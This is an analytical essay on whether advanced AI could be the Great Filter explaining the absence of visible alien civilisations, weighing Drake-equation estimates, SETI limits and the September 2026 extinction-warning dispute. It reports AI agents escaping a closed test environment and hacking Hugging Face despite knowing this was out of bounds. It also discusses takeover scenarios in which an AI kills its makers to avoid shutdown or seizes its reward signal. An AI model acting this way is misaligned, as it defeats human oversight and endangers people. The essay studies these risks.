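# AI as the Great Filter, and the case for and against human extinction from AI within decades

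## What is the Great Filter, and what do sceptics of AI extinction claim?

The Great Filter is the step, or set of steps, that keeps almost all dead matter from becoming life that spreads lastingly and visibly through space. The idea restates the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, which is that civilisations could arise in a great many places, yet we see no sign of any. The observable universe holds something like 10²² stars, and some habitable planets are billions of years older than Earth, so even a tiny chance of a civilisation at each star would seem to produce many of them. Some writers have proposed that advanced artificial intelligence is the Great Filter. Others doubt that AI will end human civilisation within the coming decades, a view that is compatible with the first.

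### Hanson's argument

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) began with the observation that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. A species can enter a new niche even if only a few of its members try. He expected the same of humanity's descendants. Most might stay at home, but in a society that leaves room for dissent some would go, and those who went and multiplied would come to outnumber the others. He put the chance that our descendants start such an expansion within a million years at better than one in a thousand. The expansion would move outward at close to the speed of light and have visible effects. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids, for instance, would change the light that reaches us from that star. Astronomers see nothing like this, and physical processes that don't involve life account very well for the planets, stars and galaxies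 they observe.

Hanson then laid out a path from a lifeless star system to an expansion of this kind, adding that the list was incomplete:

1. the right star system, with organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple cells, such as bacteria
4. single cells with a more complex structure
5. reproduction by sex
6. organisms made of many cells
7. large-brained animals that use tools
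8. humanity's present stage
9. an expansion that colonises space

The chance of completing the path is the product of the chances of each step, given the ones before it. If every step on the list had a one-in-ten chance, the product would be one in a billion, and 10²² stars would produce ten trillion expansions. We see none, so the product can't be much more than one in 10²². At least one step must therefore be extremely unlikely, or several must be very unlikely. Biologists have plausible accounts of why each early step is fairly easy, and technological optimists have a plausible account of why the last one is, but at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

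The fossil record gives less help than one might hope in identifying which step in the development of life was hardest. Hanson illustrates why with the example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials of ten digits each, so the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times harder. Anyone who looks only at successes therefore cannot tell a hard lock from a far harder one. People studying Earth's history have the same problem, because they can only examine a planet where every step succeeded.

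Hanson estimated from the spacing of fossils that there were seven to nine hard biological steps, a separate count from the list above. He took nine and added two hurdles of another kind, getting the right planet around the right star and not destroying oneself soon after reaching our stage. In a review also titled *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) calculate that eleven hurdles, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being passed, give a combined chance of 10⁻²², which roughly cancels the number of stars. This even split is only one way to divide the total, but it would give humanity a 99% chance of failing at the hurdle still ahead.

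An early filter lies before humanity's present stage and a late filter lies after it. The absence of visible civilisations determines roughly how large the whole filter must be, so the easier the past steps were, the worse the prospects for the remaining ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has therefore hoped that probes find no life on Mars, because life that arose there independently would suggest that the first steps are easy. A late filter need not kill anyone. Wilman and colleagues include limits on energy use, and civilisations that settle into a stable size and never become visible. They also report the objection that the search for other civilisations has barely begun. This objection has force against anyone who infers that nobody is sending radio signals, but less against Hanson, whose last step is an expansion so large that a casual look should reveal it.

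Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in biology. He found explanations based on the behaviour of civilisations weak because the behaviour would have to stop almost every civilisation. Even if nuclear war or ecological collapse spared only one world in a million at our stage, he pointed out, most of the filter would remain unexplained. Any proposal that AI is the filter must likewise show that AI would stop almost every civilisation.

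### The dispute of September 2026

People often use a few key terms loosely when they argue about AI extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, and alignment research is work to prevent it. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems improving AI, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability.

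All of these reached a mass audience in a single week. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). The public had reason to be receptive, because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

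A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the post its weight. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Rundown AI noted that he considers today's models low-risk and sees the danger in self-improvement. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

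The statements predict different things, though readers heard them as one warning. Coxon's covers the years to 2030, gives no probability, and reports what other people think could happen. Hubinger's runs to about 2036 and concerns the death of every human. Marks allows for outcomes short of that. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted a conditional prediction from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then most people could die. The death of most people would still be far short of extinction.

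The hostile reactions were just as mixed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). His department was by then moving its classified work away from Anthropic. Other critics said the AI companies were talking up their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. That is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it is little evidence of what the companies want and no evidence of whether the warning is correct.

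The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) made a better complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that the post was vague and offered no proof. She cited the AI correspondent Ian Krietzberg, who noted that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. This seems fair, and it applies to Hubinger's figure too, since outsiders can't check a number presented without support. But a badly supported warning is not evidence that AI is safe. Forlini herself called the issue incredibly serious and asked for more detail.

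### Three claims that people run together

The debates about alien civilisations and AI development involve three claims, which are that AI is the Great Filter, that AI is unlikely to end humanity within decades, and that people underestimate the risk. These claims are largely separate, which is easier to see with some notation. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that AI keeps from ever spreading visibly. Let *p* be the probability that AI ends humanity within, say, thirty years, and let *q* be the probability that some audience gives to that event. The first claim implies that *f* is extremely close to 1, the second that *p* is small, and the third that *p* is larger than *q*.

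If AI killed everyone on Earth and then spread through the galaxy, it would not be the Great Filter, because dead matter would still have produced something visible. In his paper, Hanson counts self-reproducing machine intelligences among the likely colonists. Wilman and colleagues raise a related difficulty for the astronomer Michael Garrett's 2024 proposal that AI ends civilisations within a century or two.

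AI could also be the Great Filter without causing human extinction within decades. Perhaps every civilisation builds an AI that keeps its makers comfortable but never lets anyone leave the home planet. The AI would then stop civilisations from spreading through space without killing anyone. Or perhaps AI does destroy nearly every civilisation, but typically five hundred years after they first build it, in which case people alive today have little to fear from it.

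Even if AI kills its makers and then falls silent, how much of the filter it explains depends on how often this happens. If Hubinger's 10% estimate applied to every civilisation in the universe, nine in ten would get through, and the paradox would be almost unchanged. If AI silenced 99.9% of them, it would account for three of the roughly twenty-two factors of ten needed to explain the silence. Someone could be far more worried about AI than Hubinger and still think, correctly, that the filter must lie mostly elsewhere.

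Extinction from AI could be unlikely and still badly underestimated. This would be the case if the true risk over thirty years were 2% while governments behaved as if it were one in a million. If the true risk were 30% and people believed it was 60%, extinction would be neither unlikely nor underestimated. Calling the risk underestimated means little without saying whose estimate is too low, because the staff of an AI company and the general public may be wrong in opposite directions.

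Although the claims are logically independent, they can still be evidence for each other. Anyone who learned that AI ends nearly all civilisations within a century or two of its invention should raise their estimate of *p* a good deal. But our failure to observe other civilisations does not by itself show that AI destroys them.

### Four grounds for doubting extinction

Scepticism about extinction within decades also comes in several kinds, because a sceptic can doubt any step in the usual account of the danger: someone builds AGI soon, it quickly becomes far more capable than humans, it acts against people, and it manages to kill all of them.

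AGI may not be near. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued along these lines in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the day after Coxon resigned. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer and records what happened. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the abilities of the underlying models are too uneven. This is a doubt about superintelligence, and someone could share it while expecting AGI soon. Newport still thinks that agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time will inevitably cause trouble, and he wants the companies to stop making them more powerful.

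Growth may be slow even if AGI arrives. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises the view of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a more specific version that he calls "lossy self-improvement". He grants that AI speeds up AI research, but argues that people still have to build the models and allocate the resources, and that superhuman skill in mathematics and software does not fix the models' weakness in intuition and creativity. He expects much smaller returns than the laboratories do.

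A powerful AI may also have no tendency to turn on people. One version of this argument is that a machine would try to dominate us only if engineers designed it to. Lambert comes close to a milder version when he interprets the recent hacking incidents as agents pursuing their assigned task by means nobody knew they had. A reader replied beneath the essay that the agents had known that hacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and that a system that does what people tell it can still be dangerous when the instructions are bad or malicious. The reader's second point is a real limit on the argument, which covers only the AI's own conduct and not the danger of a person using it against others.

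Finally, even a hostile and very capable AI might be unable to kill everyone, since it would have to reach people in remote places and shelters as well as in cities. Lambert calls the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", though he considers AI-caused attacks on infrastructure and biological disasters well worth debating. His essay says little about why such disasters would stop short of extinction.

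One of these grounds for doubt can fail while another holds. Suppose each of the four requirements has an even chance of being met if the earlier ones are. The probability of extinction by this route is then one in sixteen, about 6%. If AGI arrives, removing the first doubt, the probability doubles to one in eight, and if growth also proves fast, it rises to one in four. Misuse by people could add to any of these figures, since it does not require an AI that turns on anyone. Hubinger's 10% corresponds to about 56% for each requirement, so he and a moderate sceptic may differ by only a few percentage points on each question. A risk of one in a thousand requires about 18% for each, or great confidence that at least one requirement will not be met. Every advance in capability weakens the doubt about timing, but a good argument that some people would survive even a hostile superintelligence would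 hold however soon one arrived.

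## Could AI be the reason we see no other civilisations?

The best-known case for AI as the Great Filter comes from the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI, and later superintelligence, early in its technical history. On Earth, AI is advancing much faster than the settlement of other planets, because AI research mostly needs data and computing power, while settlement is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet many decades or even centuries away. He expects the same order everywhere, so a civilisation would face superintelligence while it still lived on one planet, with no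 second population to survive a disaster and learn from it.

Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may turn it into a weapon, and the speed of its decisions may escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligence may have no use for makers who take up energy and space, and may kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. He estimates that, either way, a civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In The Conversation, he gave a figure of less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when humanity could first exchange signals with other stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence.

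### The Drake equation

To get from a lifetime to a number of civilisations, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

Here *N* is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time. The factors are:

- *R*, the average number of stars that form in the galaxy each year
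- *f*ₚ, the fraction of stars that have planets
- *n*ₑ, the average number of planets in each such system with conditions suitable for life
- *f*ₗ, the fraction of those planets on which life develops
- *f*ᵢ, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops
- *f*ₜ, the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a technical civilisation arises
- *L*, the number of years for which such a civilisation sends out detectable signals

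Garrett takes the product of the first three factors, about 0.1 habitable planets a year, from *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020). Prantzos started with eight new stars a year, averaged over the galaxy's history, kept the 10% with masses close enough to the Sun's, and assumed that a fifth of those have a planet of roughly Earth's size and orbit. He calls that last fraction rather optimistic, but he also left out red dwarfs, and including them would multiply the number of planets by 10 to 20.

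Garrett gives the next three factors, which are biological and social, a combined value of another 0.1. That makes 0.01 new civilisations a year, or one per century, so *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. In the same way, a shop where ten customers arrive each hour and each stays half an hour contains five on average. With *L* at 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two civilisations. As Baak and Snoek (2026) point out in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, the equation also counts humanity, so at the lower end we could be the only civilisation.

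The biological 0.1 is very uncertain, and Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. His source, *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (Tsumura, 2020), lists published estimates from about 1 to below 10⁻⁴⁰. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues modelled the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They concluded that the expected wait for such steps is probably longer than the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps enormously longer. Other researchers dispute that evolution had to pass several very improbable steps, for example in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). The astronomical 0.1 may also be too high if Stern and Gerya are right, in *The importance of continents,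 oceans and plate tectonics* (2024), that a civilisation needs both continents and oceans, and that plate tectonics greatly sped up the evolution of complex life.

If the biological factors were a million times smaller than Garrett's, their product would be 10⁻⁷, and a new civilisation would appear in the galaxy only once every hundred million years. Even if each one lasted a million years, the chance that another exists at any given moment would be about 1%. We would therefore expect to hear nothing, whether or not AI destroyed civilisations.

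### How strong the filter would have to be

Garrett writes that "almost all" technical civilisations collapse, but that would not be enough to explain why we see no others. The *L* in the Drake equation is the average lifetime of a civilisation, and a few very long-lived ones can make it much higher. If 99.9% of civilisations ended within 200 years and the rest lasted a billion years, the average would be about a million years and *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, would be 10,000.

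The filter must be stricter to explain why no civilisation has spread through the galaxy, because we would see even one exception. If civilisations arise at a rate of 0.01 a year, the galaxy has produced about 100 million of them in ten billion years. Let *s* be the chance that each one escapes the filter and spreads visibly. If *s* were one in ten million, we would expect ten to have spread, and the chance that none had would be about one in 22,000. If *s* were one in 100 million, we would expect one, and the chance of none would be 37%. So the empty galaxy is unsurprising only if *s* is no higher than about one in 100 million. If AI is the only thing stopping civilisations at this stage, it has to stop at least 99.999999% of them.

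This sum assumes that civilisations have appeared at a constant rate for ten billion years. They probably haven't, since intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth. If the first five billion years produced no civilisations, the total falls to 50 million. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that probes moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so only civilisations from the latest 0.1% of its history might not have had time to reach us. Neither correction changes how strong the filter must be by much more than a factor of two.

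The size of the biological factors matters far more:

| Product of the biological factors | Civilisations in ten billion years | *N* if each lasts a million years | Highest plausible chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett) | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.0001 | no limit |

In the third row, radio silence needs no explanation, but something must still have kept about a hundred civilisations from spreading. In the last row, humanity is probably the only civilisation the galaxy has produced, so there is nothing for AI to explain. Garrett's argument therefore depends on optimistic estimates of how often biology produces civilisations. His figures imply that about one star in a thousand has hosted a civilisation at some time. If that held beyond our galaxy, for all 10²² stars in Hanson's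 argument, the filter would have to be even stricter, stopping all but about one civilisation in 10¹⁹.

### Would every civilisation take the same path?

Garrett thinks it probable that all technical civilisations will badly misjudge the effects of AI. A sympathetic review, Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), objects that this "probable" is "so soaked in our own outlook". The objection is strong because AI can explain the silence only if almost no civilisation escapes. Some species might have a single government and no rivals to race against. Others might ban advanced AI, develop it over thousands of years, or learn to control it. If only one civilisation in a million escaped in any of these ways, a hundred would have escaped by now.

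The best defence of Garrett's argument is that the failures might share a cause. If nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle, and no technical civilisation can resist building one, then nearly all of them would fail, however different they were. Garrett doesn't establish either condition. He describes real pressures on Earth, such as military competition and regulation that lags behind technology, but Earth is only one case, and we don't yet know how it will turn out.

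The claim that AI always arrives before the settlement of other planets is plausible for humans but much less certain as a rule for all civilisations. A species on a world with weak gravity, or with a second habitable planet close by, might settle space before it had good computers. If AI is a key tool for spaceflight, as Garrett expects, the two might also advance together. Ivliev points to plans by several companies to put AI data centres in orbit, including a satellite design that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, though he treats these as ambitions, not proven engineering. Building a data centre in orbit would also fall far short of building a settlement that could survive without Earth.

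Settlement might not protect anyone either. A reader commenting at Centauri Dreams argued that superintelligent machines would reach any colony before its settlers did, since they can withstand much greater acceleration. If so, whether AI or settlement comes first matters less to Garrett's argument than he supposes, but other planets are also less likely to provide the refuge he hopes for.

The paper has a more serious internal tension. Garrett notes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would outlive them, and nothing in his account prevents it from leaving the planet. Only the nuclear war destroys the machines as well, and he places that war before superintelligence arrives.

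### What the searches have ruled out

The failure to detect any signals is consistent with short lifetimes, as Garrett says, but also with very long ones, because astronomers have searched so little. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, modelled the radio search as a space of eight dimensions, including a signal's frequency, position, strength and timing. They calculated that several large search programmes had together covered about the same fraction of this space as a large hot tub or small swimming pool is of Earth's oceans. One search of 692 nearby stars could not rule out a network of one-megawatt beacons less than a light-year apart. Short-lived transmitters are even harder to detect. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites an earlier estimate that, if the whole search space were Earth's oceans, astronomers had searched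 2,100 litres for transmitters that last three billion years, but only 0.07 millilitres, about a drop, for those that last 100 years, the lifetime Garrett has in mind.

Targeted surveys can typically detect a transmitter as powerful as the former Arecibo telescope's radar out to roughly 30 to 160 light-years, according to *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026). Most have looked for signals in a very narrow band of frequencies, which nature doesn't produce. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked instead for emission spread over a wide band, like most modern transmissions on Earth. He used a sky survey from the Very Large Array radio telescope to check stars within about 330 light-years. Matching the stars with a catalogue of radio sources initially gave 51 likely associations. Fifty were known natural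 emitters, and the other source turned out not to be at the star.

Croft's typical limit for a single star was 400 million watts per hertz of bandwidth. Earth's combined leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, a millionth of that. Even a civilisation using roughly a whole planet's energy supply would emit only about 400,000 watts per hertz on the estimate he cites, a thousandth of the limit. The survey would therefore have missed civilisations like ours even if every one of those stars had one.

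Better telescopes would not settle the matter quickly. If civilisations lasted a million years, thousands of times longer than Garrett thinks, his equation would give 10,000 in the galaxy now, or one for every ten million stars. Croft's sample of 210,191 stars would contain 0.02 of them on average, so even a perfect search of it would probably find nothing. We therefore can't tell from the radio silence so far whether we live in a galaxy where AI kills everyone within two centuries or one where civilisations routinely survive for a million years.

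Searches for very large-scale engineering have tested something closer to Hanson's argument. A civilisation that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. Wright and colleagues report that an earlier survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. They regard this as a weak first limit, since a species could fill a galaxy and use far less of its starlight.

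*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) offers another explanation for the silence. It replaces *L* with the time during which our instruments could detect a civilisation's technology, and assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable from afar and becoming obsolete. That takes about twenty doublings, so if technology doubles every five years, the window lasts 100 years. The equation again gives one or two detectable civilisations, but this time the others may have lived on for aeons using technology we can't recognise. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) shortens the window to less than about 20 years for civilisations whose progress is driven by superintelligence. The silence and the equation's result are therefore consistent with both mass death and lasting success. Garrett acknowledges that waste heat is an exception to the short window, because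 any technology that uses energy must produce it.

### Bailey's version and the case for regulation

A year before Garrett's paper, Mark Bailey reached a similar conclusion by elimination in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). Bailey, who heads a department at the National Intelligence University in the United States, first sets aside natural causes. He cites an estimate that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 14,000 per year, and argues that life should start easily because we should treat Earth as an average planet. Among the dangers civilisations create for themselves, he considers climate change slow enough to allow a response, and nuclear weapons hard to make and subject to controls. That leaves technologies that are hard to understand and control, and he considers AI the leading candidate.

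Bailey rules out the alternatives too quickly. Hanson's example of the locks shows why we can infer little from Earth's success about how often other planets succeed, and even if life starts easily, complex cells and intelligence could still be obstacles. Bailey also treats the fact that we have already survived nuclear weapons as evidence that they are not the filter. Yet earlier in the same essay he warns, correctly, that survivors underestimate catastrophes because they could not have observed a fatal one.

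Bailey admits that there is currently no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. He also suggests that the filter might be an alien AI that travels through space destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. This could explain why we meet no biological civilisations, but it requires a machine civilisation that has spread through space, and Garrett says we don't see one.

Bailey recommends that the United States lead an effort towards a global moratorium on some AI research, and Garrett recommends strict international regulation and faster progress towards settling other planets. Very little of this advice depends on astronomy. Garrett based his figure of 100 to 200 years on expectations about AI and spaceflight on Earth, not on observations of the sky. He applied those expectations to other civilisations, then presented the result as a warning to Earth. If biologists showed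 that we are alone in the galaxy, that would explain why we see no other civilisations, but autonomous weapons would be just as dangerous.

If AI were the filter, the absence of other visible civilisations would give us little reason to expect regulation to work. On Garrett's figures, about 100 million civilisations came before ours. Many of them would presumably have seen the danger and tried to regulate AI, and practically all of those attempts would have failed.

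## Would an AI that destroyed its makers be visible from here?

An AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space and show up in our telescopes. This is the main objection to the idea that AI is the Great Filter. In steps, it runs:

1. An AI that is able and willing to destroy its makers probably has an open-ended goal, one it can always achieve more of.
2. More energy and matter help with almost any goal of that kind.
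3. One planet and one star hold only so much of either, so the AI sends machines to other stars.
4. Within some millions of years the machines change their galaxy in ways that outsiders can see, or they arrive where the outsiders live.
5. We see no such changes, and no machines have taken over the Earth.
6. AIs of this kind must therefore be extremely rare, so they can't be what silences nearly every civilisation.

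An AI that outlives its makers and spreads on a visible scale is an expanding AI, and it counts as having passed the filter.

### How the objection developed

Katja Grace, who wrote an honours thesis on the filter in 2010, set out the argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI on Earth rapidly gained power and remade the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire filter. No earlier civilisation in our part of the universe can have done the same, or it would already have remade our surroundings. Anyone who expects such an AI must therefore place the whole filter in the steps behind us. Grace took this as a reason to think that both an AI takeover on that scale and a peaceful expansion were less likely than they had seemed.

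In 2010, Hanson looked for dangers that could make up a late filter. He ruled out hostile AI and fast-spreading nanomachines because both would leave visible marks, but kept others, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and a world regime that ends growth. People might survive most of the remaining dangers by sheltering in refuges, so he called for more and better refuges.

In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), Gregory Lewis argued that the fear of unfriendly AI (UFAI) and the fear of a late filter count against each other. If many civilisations reach our stage and something then stops them, it isn't expanding AI, because we would see the AIs. If expanding AI usually follows our stage, few civilisations can have got this far, and most of the filter is behind us. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong reduced the argument to two possibilities, that the filter comes early or that AI is hard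 to build. He left out the case where AI is easy to build but some other disaster nearly always happens just before it. That case seems unlikely, since different species would presumably invent things in different orders.

This argument doesn't show that AI is safe. Lewis allowed that a planet might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, which might then have one chance in ten of getting through an intelligence explosion. In that case the sky would be empty, and AI would still be the most dangerous thing its inventors ever built. A commenter added that people at the Singularity Institute, which worked mainly on the danger from AI, thought hostile AI made the silence harder to explain and had never considered it the explanation.

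### Evidence for two dangers at once

In *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), the economist James Miller turned this opposition into a set of Bayesian models, in which new evidence shifts probability between rival hypotheses. The models assume that we face at most one of two dangers, a late filter or a hostile AGI. Miller finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both than if it has it for only one.

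An example with invented numbers shows how this could be. Suppose we live in one of three worlds. In the first, a late filter will silently stop us. In the second, an expanding AI will kill us. In the third, neither will happen and we will survive. We might find evidence for a late filter, evidence for lethal AI, or both. Within each world, finding one kind of evidence doesn't change the chance of finding the other.

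| World | Probability beforehand | Chance of late-filter evidence | Chance of lethal-AI evidence | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late filter | 25% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Lethal expanding AI | 25% | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Neither | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Before we have any evidence, the chance of survival is 50%. If we find late-filter evidence before looking for lethal-AI evidence, the chance falls to 18%. If we then find lethal-AI evidence too, it rises to 53%, because each finding would be almost impossible if what the other suggests were true, and the most likely explanation becomes that both are false alarms.

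The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, which may be why Miller says "possibly". Raising the two 1% entries to 10% makes false alarms as common in each danger's world as in the safe world. The chance of survival is then 17% after one kind of evidence and 10% after both, so two alarms are worse than one, as intuition suggests.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether surviving civilisations spread or stay quiet. If civilisations like ours can easily build an expanding AI, few such civilisations can have existed, so we shouldn't expect to find signs that the early steps were easy. The same is true if civilisations like ours usually survive and spread. The safe world can produce more false alarms of a late filter than the AI world only if many of its survivors stay quiet, so the example's optimism depends on quiet survival being fairly common.

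### Could we have missed it?

The fourth step of the objection, that the machines become visible or reach us, depends on how far they would get. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that self-copying probes would cross the galaxy so quickly that their absence shows nobody here ever launched any. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to all galaxies, with a deliberately bare model. A galaxy starts out untouched. It changes for good if someone in it launches a self-spreading process, or if the front of such a process arrives from elsewhere. The fraction of galaxies changed by now is

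*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the average number of launches that happened early enough and near enough to have reached a given galaxy. *X* rises in proportion to the launch rate. For launches in other galaxies it also rises with the cube of the speed, since a front that moves twice as fast sweeps out eight times the volume.

If the fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light and launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to change half the universe by today. Ten times as many launches, or one for every 10¹⁶ stars, would change more than 99.9%. If the fronts move at almost the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would change half. In an interview for *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* (Williams, 2026), Kipping included AI-powered self-reproducing machines among the processes he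 had in mind. The result surprised him because he had expected the expansion of space to keep most galaxies out of each other's reach.

Kipping assumes that a changed galaxy stops producing observers like us, but nothing about how it looks, so his argument does not depend on telescopes. It does depend on machines that can cross the gaps between galaxies and never stop spreading, and nobody has shown that such machines are possible. Someone who doubts them still has to explain why our own galaxy has not been changed, when on Garrett's figures about 100 million civilisations in it have had the chance to set off such a change.

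Infrared telescopes provide a separate test by searching for waste heat from civilisations. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), the search has now covered about three million galaxies without finding any. The astronomer Brian Lacki concluded from this that civilisations using a whole galaxy's energy effectively do not exist in the observable universe.

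*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for searches that find nothing. If a search finds no cases among *N* galaxies in which it would have detected one, the true fraction is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. For three million galaxies, that is one in a million. However, the limit covers only machines that capture a very large share of a galaxy's starlight. Earlier mid-infrared searches could exclude only civilisations that intercepted at least 50 to 80% of it, because dust, bursts of star formation and matter falling into giant black holes also make galaxies glow in the infrared.

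### Four ways to kill and stay unseen

Defenders of the AI filter can reply that a lethal AI might not expand, or might expand without being seen. An AI with limited goals might stay where it is. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested one that engages in wireheading, meaning it takes control of its own reward signal and then has no goal except to keep the signal high. Such an AI would have no obvious reason to spread to other stars.

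To be the Great Filter, an AI would have to be ambitious enough to kill everyone and still never spread beyond its home. This is possible, because an AI might kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, and want nothing more afterwards. But an AI that cares so much about staying switched on also has reason to worry about asteroids, the death of its star and rival machines, and a second home would help with all of them.

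The AI might also die along with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war scenario. Or it might release a virus before it could run power stations and chip factories without people, then shut down when the electricity failed. This seems to me the most natural way for both to die and fall silent, but it requires the AI to be able to kill a civilisation before it can replace that civilisation's workers, and a patient AI would wait until it could do both.

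*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it strikes after a civilisation has self-replicating probes, because the probes carry on without the civilisation. Since such probes need AI to work, an AI that destroys its makers and leaves only silence must do so after the civilisation has dangerous AI but before the civilisation or its AI has launched any probes.

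An AI might instead spread without being noticed. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations of the Drake equation in which AI dominates the Milky Way in most runs and the universe in virtually all of them. The paper suggests that an AI that met an unrelated biological species would probably see it as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it. This might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why the stars look untouched, since a machine could ignore us and still have a use for the Sun's energy.

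Finally, an AI might spread so fast that nobody sees it coming. Another commenter on Lewis's essay worked out that a front moving at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind its own light. Anyone in its path would have a century in which to notice it. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give formulas for the general case. Let *A* be the average number of expanding civilisations that have arisen within the region whose light has had time to reach us, and let *v* be their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Then:

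- the average number we could see is *A* × (1 − *v*³)
- the chance that none has yet taken over a given place is e^(−*A* × *v*³)

At half the speed of light, 88% of the *A* civilisations would be visible on average. At 99% of the speed of light, only 3% would be. So speed does hide them, but it also means that they take over far more of the universe. If *A* is 5, the numbers come out like this:

| Speed of expansion | Chance that a place is still free | Chance that a free place sees no expansion | Chance of both |
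|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 99% of light speed | 0.8% | 86% | 0.7% |

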